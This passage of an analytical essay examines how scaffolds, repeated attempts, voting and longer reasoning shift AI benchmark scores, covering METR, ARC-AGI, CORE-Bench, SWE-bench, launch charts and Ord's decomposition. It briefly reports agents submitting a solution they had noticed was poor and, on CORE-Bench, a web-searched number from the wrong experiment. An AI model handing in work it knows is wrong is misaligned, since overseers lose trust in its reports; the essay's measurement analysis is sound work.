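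METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and recalculates both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance alone would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. GPT-5 may therefore have done somewhat worse in Codex, OpenAI's own product, than in Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

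One possible explanation is that the commercial scaffolds needed more tokens. The limit was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 in either scaffold, and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR measured the horizon again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result was almost the same. METR doesn't describe a similar rerun for Codex.

The transcripts point to a different explanation. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and correcting the agent, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

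METR says its versions of the two products were still rough, and that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might improve results moderately. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better suited to Codex, though METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would be large for a forecaster, since it equals nearly seven months of progress at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found. The bootstrap percentages also don't measure the size of a difference, so METR could have missed a moderate one in either direction. Still, METR had earlier tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement in those tests either.

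In preliminary measurements with METR's two scaffolds, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Using either scaffold for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

### Memory between moves on ARC-AGI-3

The gap between harnesses for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 is far larger than any METR found. The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, because ARC Prize reports the best result in each harness. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at the same effort.

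| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra did better with reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

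The Provider Adapter improves the model's memory by keeping its reasoning and condensing long conversations. OpenAI found that in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. For example, if Sol worked out that a certain tile rotates a wall but didn't put this in its notes, it would have to work it out again on the next move. With both of the adapter's features on, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

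The gain didn't come from more computation. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Astra's best result cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and it ran the Sol experiment itself on the public games. But ARC Prize produced the Astra results, on games that are not public.

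### The CORE-Bench rerun

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that runs many models in standard scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that before HAL, evaluators had tested four or more of its models in one shared scaffold on only two of its benchmarks.

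HAL's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench was CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Code did far better. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
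| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. The score later rose to 95% because the team corrected grading errors, so that further increase is not an effect of the scaffold. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 against $169. With 45 tasks and one run per entry, the 9-point loss for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could be chance. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks and is much less likely to be chance.

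The HAL team had assumed that one scaffold would serve all models about equally well, but said this might no longer be true. They guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

Later results don't fit either guess very well. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, members of the same team corrected the benchmark and tested newer models on its 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 instead scored higher with Codex (94.9%) than with CORE-Agent (51.3%) at the same reasoning effort. For Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 8 points (82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code), so some of the original gap may have come from faulty tasks.

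The logs contain some clues to why GPT-5.4 did so badly. It read answers off an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading a figure worked well when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time as a fallback after the agent had abandoned the code. In one task, a fault in the set-up meant that the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment, while Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold repaired the links.

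### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Many people in the field expect scaffolds to affect scores less as models improve, since a better model should need less help. The results on SWE-bench support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

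The gap between scaffolds is smaller for newer models partly because their scores are closer to the ceiling, but apparently not only for that reason. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling, the gap between the worst and best scaffold is about 2.7 for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.2 for Opus 4 and 4.5. The last figure is weak evidence because it mixes two versions of Opus and covers only three scaffolds. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers at least six, and the range tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared.

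Simple scaffolds have become good enough for many coding tasks. In July 2025, SWE-bench's developers reported a score of 65% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, each in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds with more tools. The choice of scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in one of the others, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. METR's null result is consistent with these findings.

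Outside these coding tests, some of the largest gaps belong to some of the strongest models.

| Model | Benchmark | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% | 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | 33% | 78% | *CORE-Bench Hard* |
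| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Bench v1.1 | 51.3% | 94.9% | *Life After Benchmark Saturation* |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

(The 33% for Opus 4.5 comes from a third scaffold, which HAL built for general use.)

Starace tested the claim on GAIA and registered his predictions beforehand. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst of his three scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models in the study. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software error, and falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. Some gap between the best and worst of three results is expected by chance, so 6 points is little evidence of a real effect. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, partly to save money. The scaffolds that plan before acting may have replaced reasoning that Opus would normally do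 itself, in which case the gap would be smaller with reasoning switched on.

The simplest possible explanation for the differing results is that some tasks leave more room for improvement. Opus 4.5 scores well on SWE-bench Verified in any decent scaffold, but on the harder SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues report that its score differed by 9.5 points between a standard scaffold and Claude Code. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold.

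The effect of a harness also depends on where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent that loses part of its history can reopen the files to see what it has changed. On ARC-AGI-3, the model's knowledge of the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes, so a harness that discards the reasoning hurts performance much more.

It also matters whether the agent can find out that it is wrong. A coding agent can run tests in almost any scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the odds of success were about twice as high when the agent tested its work after the last edit. On CORE-Bench, the agent gets no feedback when it computes the wrong quantity, a mistake that accounts for 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures.

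The claim seems roughly right for scaffolds that make up for a weakness, for example by planning for a model that plans badly. Models have needed less of this help over time, at least in coding. The claim seems wrong for scaffolds that remove something the model learned to rely on in training, as the Standard harness did with Astra's earlier reasoning. The loss from removing it can grow as developers train models to work over longer conversations. An evaluator who keeps the same minimal scaffold for years to treat all models alike may therefore put newer models at a growing disadvantage.

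## How much do repeated attempts change the score of one model?

Extra attempts can raise a model's score even when the scaffold stays the same. The gain depends on how the model's failures are spread across tasks and on the method for picking one answer from many.

### The pass@k estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to let a model try each task k times and count the tasks with at least one success. The result varies a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew more samples than they needed and averaged over every possible group of k. For one task, their estimator is

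pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples the model produced, c is the number that were correct, and k is the number of attempts the score allows. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group contains a correct one and pass@k is 1. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all tasks.

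Three of the five answers to the earlier train question were correct. Five answers form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs, and only one pair has two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 90%. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead underestimates pass@k on average. Here, with a success rate of 60%, that formula gives 84%.

A model's pass@k is hard to predict from its single-attempt score. If attempts are independent, a model that scores 10% with one attempt per task can have a pass@10 anywhere from 10% to 65%. It is 10% if the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, and 65% (1 − 0.9^10) if the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

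On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. Most of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it rarely or never solves, so a few more attempts won't help much.

The number of attempts allowed can change which model scores higher. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beat Meta's Code-LLaMA-Python-13B by 47.0% to 43.3% with one attempt per problem, but lost by 92.1% to 94.1% with 100. These gaps are small, and the sampling settings may have differed, which matters because the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best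 for one attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, since more varied samples help when only one has to be right.

The number of attempts can also change the trend. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a pattern where training a model to reason raises its pass@1 but lowers its pass@k. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports scores for several values of k, from 1 to 256. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), further training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, from 72.9% to 77.3%, but both versions converged to 93.3% with many attempts. The improvement would appear on a chart of pass@1 but not on a chart of pass@k at large k. I would not call either chart wrong, because the new version is better for a user who gets one answer, but it doesn't solve more problems when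 given many attempts.

### Choosing one answer from many

Pass@k describes a usable system only when the system has a way to recognise a correct answer. Codex-S, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample. With 100 samples, its score rose by about 40 points, to 77.5%, when the benchmark's own tests were used to choose the answer, but by only about 7 points, to 44.5%, when the system submitted the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model.

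A majority vote doesn't need this check, but it helps only if the correct answer is also the model's most common one. For example, if a model always answers the train question with either 205, which is correct, or 325, which is wrong, a vote over many attempts will tend to pick 205 only if the model gives that answer more than half the time.

| Number of samples | 1 | 5 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
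| Vote, if 60% of samples are correct | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| Vote, if 40% of samples are correct | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| Pass@k, if 40% of samples are correct | 40% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model gives the correct answer to a task 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, taking more samples makes a majority vote less likely to be correct, even as it raises pass@k, which counts the task as solved if any sample is correct. A correct answer that appears 40% of the time can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered and none comes near 40%. As the number of samples grows, the vote's score on a benchmark levels off at the share of tasks on which the correct answer is the model's most common one.

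A system can also use a scoring model, often called a reward model, to rate the answers and submit the highest-rated one. This can select a correct answer that appears only once, which a vote almost never does. But the scoring model makes mistakes, and a larger set of samples contains more wrong answers that it might overrate.

### How the gain grows with more samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured pass@k, which it calls coverage, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

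That comparison favours the DeepSeek model, because the benchmark's hidden tests were used to choose among its 250 attempts, and a programmer fixing a new bug doesn't have such tests. The same problem affects the paper's cost comparison, in which five DeepSeek attempts solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 and one GPT-4o attempt solved 24.0% for $39.

They found that coverage c often follows

log c ≈ a · k^b

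where a and b are fitted for each model and benchmark. Over much of the range, this looks like a straight line when the number of samples is on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of points. The fit is less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it works poorly in some cases.

The gains mostly disappear when no test can pick out the correct answer. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best score from choosing answers by voting or with reward models rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Coverage also becomes hard to interpret with this many samples. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH with one attempt, reached 57% with 10,000. Many MATH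 answers are small whole numbers, so I suspect a good part of that increase came from lucky guesses.

More recent results look similar, although the evidence on selection comes from small models. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models, including Qwen3.5-4B and MAI-UI-8B, on finding the right place to click on a screen. Taking eight samples and picking a correct one whenever there was one scored 5.1 to 11.0 points higher than the model's default answer. Submitting the most central of the eight points, which is roughly a vote for coordinates, changed the score by −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the default answer was wrong and a sample was right, often only one or two of the eight were right, so the centre of the group was usually somewhere else. Frontier models also still gain from repeated attempts, for example on SRE-Bench.

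### Charts and forecasts that mixed different numbers of attempts

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer from repeated attempts. The 50.3% was the best MATH score as of June 2022. In 2021, forecasters recruited for a project by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had predicted that the best score would be 12.7%, and people in the field often cite the gap between 12.7% and 50.3% as a case of forecasters badly underestimating AI.

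The earlier best score, about 7%, came from single answers, so the comparable rise was from 7% to 34%. By that measure, the forecast was 21 points too low rather than 38. That is still a large error, but voting accounts for nearly half of the 38 points. The question allowed more than single answers, so forecasters could have allowed for better testing methods, though any who extrapolated from earlier scores did not.

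When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model with GPT-4 using different numbers of attempts, which could affect which model ranked first. Google's chart for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, showed Gemini Ultra at 90.0% and GPT-4 at 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's score used 32 chains of thought per question. If enough of them agreed, the system submitted the majority answer, and otherwise it submitted the model's single most likely answer. GPT-4's prompt included five worked examples, and it answered each question once.

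Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), shows that the ranking of Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU depends on the protocol. With five worked examples and one answer, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. With the 32-sample method for both, Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3%. On a trend line, Gemini's launch looked like a 3.6-point gain in the best score, but this compares Gemini's 32-sample score with GPT-4's one-answer score. With one answer each, the best score had not risen since GPT-4.

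In February 2025 xAI published a chart of results on AIME 2025, that year's version of the mathematics exam. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) reports that the chart showed two Grok 3 models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The chart left out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64, a majority vote over 64 samples. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives Grok's scores with and without the vote.

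| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on xAI's chart |

With one attempt each, o3-mini-high was ahead of both Grok models. The vote also reversed the order of the two Grok models. The exam has only 30 questions, and o3-mini-high's score came from a different evaluator, so I would not put much weight on a gap of 5 or 10 points. But xAI's chart gave no good evidence that Grok was ahead. xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons too (Tech Edition, 2025). OpenAI's comparisons had mostly been between its own models, but these can still distort a trend line, which relies on comparisons between one company's successive models.

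Developers have also reported results from parallel attempts when launching models, in varying detail. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it gave the model a rating of 2727 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), the rating came from a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of samples, so nobody outside OpenAI could make a like-for-like comparison with earlier models.

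Anthropic's launch post for Claude 4, in May 2025, reported scores both for one attempt and for several. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. It scored 80.2% when Anthropic ran several attempts, threw out those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This selection didn't use the hidden tests, so a user could in principle do the same. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 62.3% with one attempt and about 70% with a similar method. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore gained about 10 points under either protocol, but a chart that compared 62.3% with 80.2% would show a gain of about 18 points.

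### ARC-AGI-1, from one answer to a thousand

ARC-AGI-1 has the longest public record of how sampling affects scores. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Two answers are allowed per test grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes three evaluation sets: 400 public tasks, 100 semi-private tasks for models that run on a company's servers, and 100 private tasks for programs that run offline.

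Even before language models did well on the benchmark, coverage was much higher than the score of any one system. In the 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. All the entries used some form of brute-force program search.

| System | Samples per task | Semi-private set | Public set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 1 | 5% | 9% | not given |
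| GPT-4o, with Greenblatt's program search | about 2,000 | 43% | 42% | entry limit of $10,000 |
| o3-preview | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 per semi-private task |
| o3-preview | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 per semi-private task |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI from 5% to 43% in 2024 without a new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that he sampled 2,048 programs per task. GPT-4o wrote Python programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids. Greenblatt's software ran them on the example pairs and had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures. Because every task comes with examples, the software could use them to select programs without access to the answers. A selected program could still be wrong, since a program can fit three examples and fail on the fourth grid.

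Not all 38 points came from sampling, since the approach also needed a lot of prompt engineering. But Greenblatt found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like his would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. That works out at less than 3 points for each doubling of the number of programs.

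OpenAI's o3-preview scored 11.8 points higher on ARC-AGI's semi-private set with 1,024 samples per task than with 6, passing 85%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that it used 5.7 billion tokens with 1,024 samples and 33.5 million with 6. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the gain came from more samples, not longer ones. The post doesn't explain how the system chose among the samples.

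With 6 samples, o3-preview beat Greenblatt's system with 2,048 by 33 points, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o can't have come from the number of samples. The samples are not equivalent, however, because each of o3-preview's contained far more reasoning than a short program does. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. There is no published single-sample score for o3-preview to compare with GPT-4o's 5%.

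The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the semi-private set. It was a different model, with less test-time compute and no direct training on ARC tasks. A forecaster who lists both models as "o3" could therefore record a score anywhere from 41% to 88%.

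The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that people were reading too much into the o3-preview results. ARC Prize's chart had no results for o1 and o3 at the same cost, and the high setting of o3 used over 1,000 times as much computation as the low setting of o1. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold drop takes five years. On his view, the jump from 32% to 88% therefore showed what would be affordable around 2030 and should not be treated as three months of progress.

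The criticism of the chart seems right to me, but the wait was much shorter than five years. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, from 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per task. That is nearly 7,000 times cheaper than o3-preview's 87.5%, and well below the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people. The exact ratio is uncertain, because BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports earlier estimates for o3-preview of about $3,000 and then possibly $30,000 per task. Newer models have also had longer to pick up public ARC tasks in training. Even so, the expensive score of December 2024 was a good guide to what a cheap model could do less than two years later.

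Program search improved over the same period. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a system built on Grok 4 that reached 79.6%, and another that reached 77.1% for an estimated $2.56 per task. As of November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are tied at 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*, so extra samples can barely raise their scores.

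## How much of the gain from reasoning models comes from thinking longer?

Sampling and voting use extra computation by running a model many times, while a reasoning model can use it within a single answer. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had also released reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely. Older models also wrote chains of thought, but this training made much longer ones useful.

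Even if an evaluator gives an old and a new model the same question, with the same prompt and one attempt each, the new model might use 10 or 30 times as many tokens. A chart of scores by release date combines the effects of training and the extra tokens into a single jump.

Whether the gain comes from longer thinking or better models matters for a forecast, because a developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute with every answer. If an answer costs one cent, using 30 times as many tokens raises the cost to only 30 cents, but doing that three times over uses 27,000 times as many tokens and raises it to $270. If the faster progress since 2024 came mainly from this kind of spending, it has to slow down once an answer costs as much as a person's work. Progress that comes mainly from better models doesn't have this limit.

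### Ord's decomposition

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to separate the two effects with public data. This required a reasoning model and the model it was built from. He used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed it was built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. The scores and token counts came from Epoch AI, which had tested Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking turned off and with several token budgets for thinking.

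The calculation has four steps:

1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's scores on a benchmark against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Use the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with as few tokens as Sonnet 3.6 wrote.
3. Subtract Sonnet 3.6's actual score. The difference is the gain at equal tokens, which Ord credits to reinforcement learning.
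4. Credit the rest of the rise, up to Sonnet 3.7's score with its longest reasoning, to the extra tokens.

If Sonnet 3.6 writes n₀ tokens and Sonnet 3.7 writes n₁ at its longest setting, then

total gain = [S₃.₇(n₀) − S₃.₆(n₀)] + b · log₁₀(n₁ / n₀)

where S is the score and b is the slope of the line, in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The bracket is the gain at equal tokens, and the last term is the gain from longer reasoning.

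Ord did this for the hardest level of MATH, for GPQA Diamond, and for OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, Sonnet 3.7's longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6. The 28-point gain over that range is about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, or a little under 6 for each doubling. Ord concludes that most of the gain from training reasoning models has come through longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

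### Why the same data gave an even split

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had already compared the same two models and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain.

They measured the improvement in compute-equivalent gains, the unit Davidson and colleagues used for prompting techniques. They estimated these gains by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against training compute for a family of models. For Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned on, the central estimate was a gain of about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. About half of this, on a logarithmic scale, came from switching from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off, so the switch and turning thinking on each multiplied the equivalent compute by roughly 3.

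The analyses differ mainly in which gains they credit to training and which to thinking. Ho and Berg credited training with everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with thinking turned off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, while Ord credited the gain from those extra tokens to thinking.

At 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, writing two to three times as many would add about 6 to 9 points on MATH. Counting those points as an effect of training would raise its share of the 34-point gain from 18% to roughly 34–44%. On GPQA Diamond, the same adjustment would raise training's share from 37% to a little over half. The choice of unit could account for some of the remaining difference, since equal multiples of training compute need not add equal numbers of points.

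Ord's estimate also depends on which change he makes first. He switches to the new model at the old number of tokens and then adds tokens, so any gain that requires both the new model and the extra tokens counts as a gain from tokens. The opposite order would start by letting Sonnet 3.6 write 30 times as much. If Sonnet 3.6 gained nothing from this, all 34 points on MATH would come from the switch to Sonnet 3.7, and the model's share, averaged over the two orders, would be 20 points, or 59%. If Sonnet 3.6 gained 10 points from the extra tokens, perhaps by voting over many short answers, the model's average share would be 15 points, or 44%.

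The 82% is therefore best read as the share of the gain that Sonnet 3.7 would lose if it had to be as brief as Sonnet 3.6. This is the right number for estimating what the improvement costs to use. It doesn't mean, and Ord doesn't claim, that 82% of the gain was available without the new training. He says the training taught the model to use the longer reasoning productively.

### How far one pair of models can be trusted

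Ord's assumption about the base model could be wrong. Ho and Berg thought it plausible because Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the upgrade included other improvements, part of the gain at equal token counts came from them, and reinforcement learning contributed even less than Ord estimated, which would strengthen his conclusion. The error would not matter to a forecaster who only wants to separate gains due to better models from gains due to longer answers, because the other improvements also make the model better.

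The straight-line extrapolation is a bigger weakness. Sonnet 3.7 writes more than Sonnet 3.6 even with thinking off, so its score at Sonnet 3.6's length has to be extrapolated, and a straight line can't continue for long as scores approach 0% or 100%. Ord acknowledges that this exaggerates the 92% figure for Mock AIME. He also tried several S-shaped curves, and with each one the gain at equal tokens was still substantially smaller than the gain from longer reasoning. The finding that longer reasoning contributed more on that benchmark therefore looks more reliable than the exact percentage.

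All three benchmarks consist of mathematics or science questions with definite answers, which suit reasoning models well. Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on a wider range of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models showed little sign of a gain on GeoBench, which tests guessing where a photo was taken, or on a creative writing benchmark. Ord's percentages can't be applied to such tasks because there is hardly any gain to divide.

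The biggest gap for forecasting is that Ord studied the change from an ordinary model to an early reasoning model, while progress since then has been from one reasoning model to the next. Further training could raise scores at every token count, increase the gain from additional tokens, or extend that gain to longer chains of thought. Ord calls comparing successive reasoning models an even more important next step than testing other companies' models, but says that outsiders can't do it cleanly with public models because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning.

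### The falling cost of a fixed score

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's wider argument about the costs of reasoning models. It accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes with longer outputs, and that some new tasks take more steps. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly after a model first reaches it.

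On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for a similar score. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year. Overall, Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

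At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Developers can achieve this by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, training models to reason more concisely, and running models on cheaper hardware. For example, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

The cost of scoring about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell much faster, by 7,000-fold, but the starting point was o3-preview with 1,024 samples per task, an unusually expensive way to get that score. Epoch gives reasons to expect costs to fall less in practice than on benchmarks. Small models trained on a larger model's output seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents.

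The FrontierMath result is good evidence that later models were better at equal cost. If GPT-5.2 could match o4-mini's score for a third of the money, it should score higher for the same money. However, GPT-5.2 is a full-sized model and o4-mini is a small one, so the result does not compare two generations of the same product.

Falling costs don't fully answer Ord's argument, however, because a frontier trend line consists of the best models at the time of their release, and these can become more expensive even while matching last year's performance gets cheaper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* (2026) reports that running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten evaluations, cost $4,970 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 5.7% higher. But Anthropic had doubled its price per token, which accounts for the whole increase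 in cost. Fable 5 probably generated about as many tokens as Opus 4.8, so higher spending per answer doesn't always mean longer thinking.

Epoch also disputes Ord's low expectations for further reinforcement learning. Ord compared two panels of the chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the test-time compute would take roughly two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much. Epoch responds that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the slopes depend on only a few points, and that training methods have probably improved since. In one study of smaller training runs, a newer method gave more than twice the slope of an older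 one, so the 10,000-fold figure describes early training methods at best.

### Larger tasks or more spending per task

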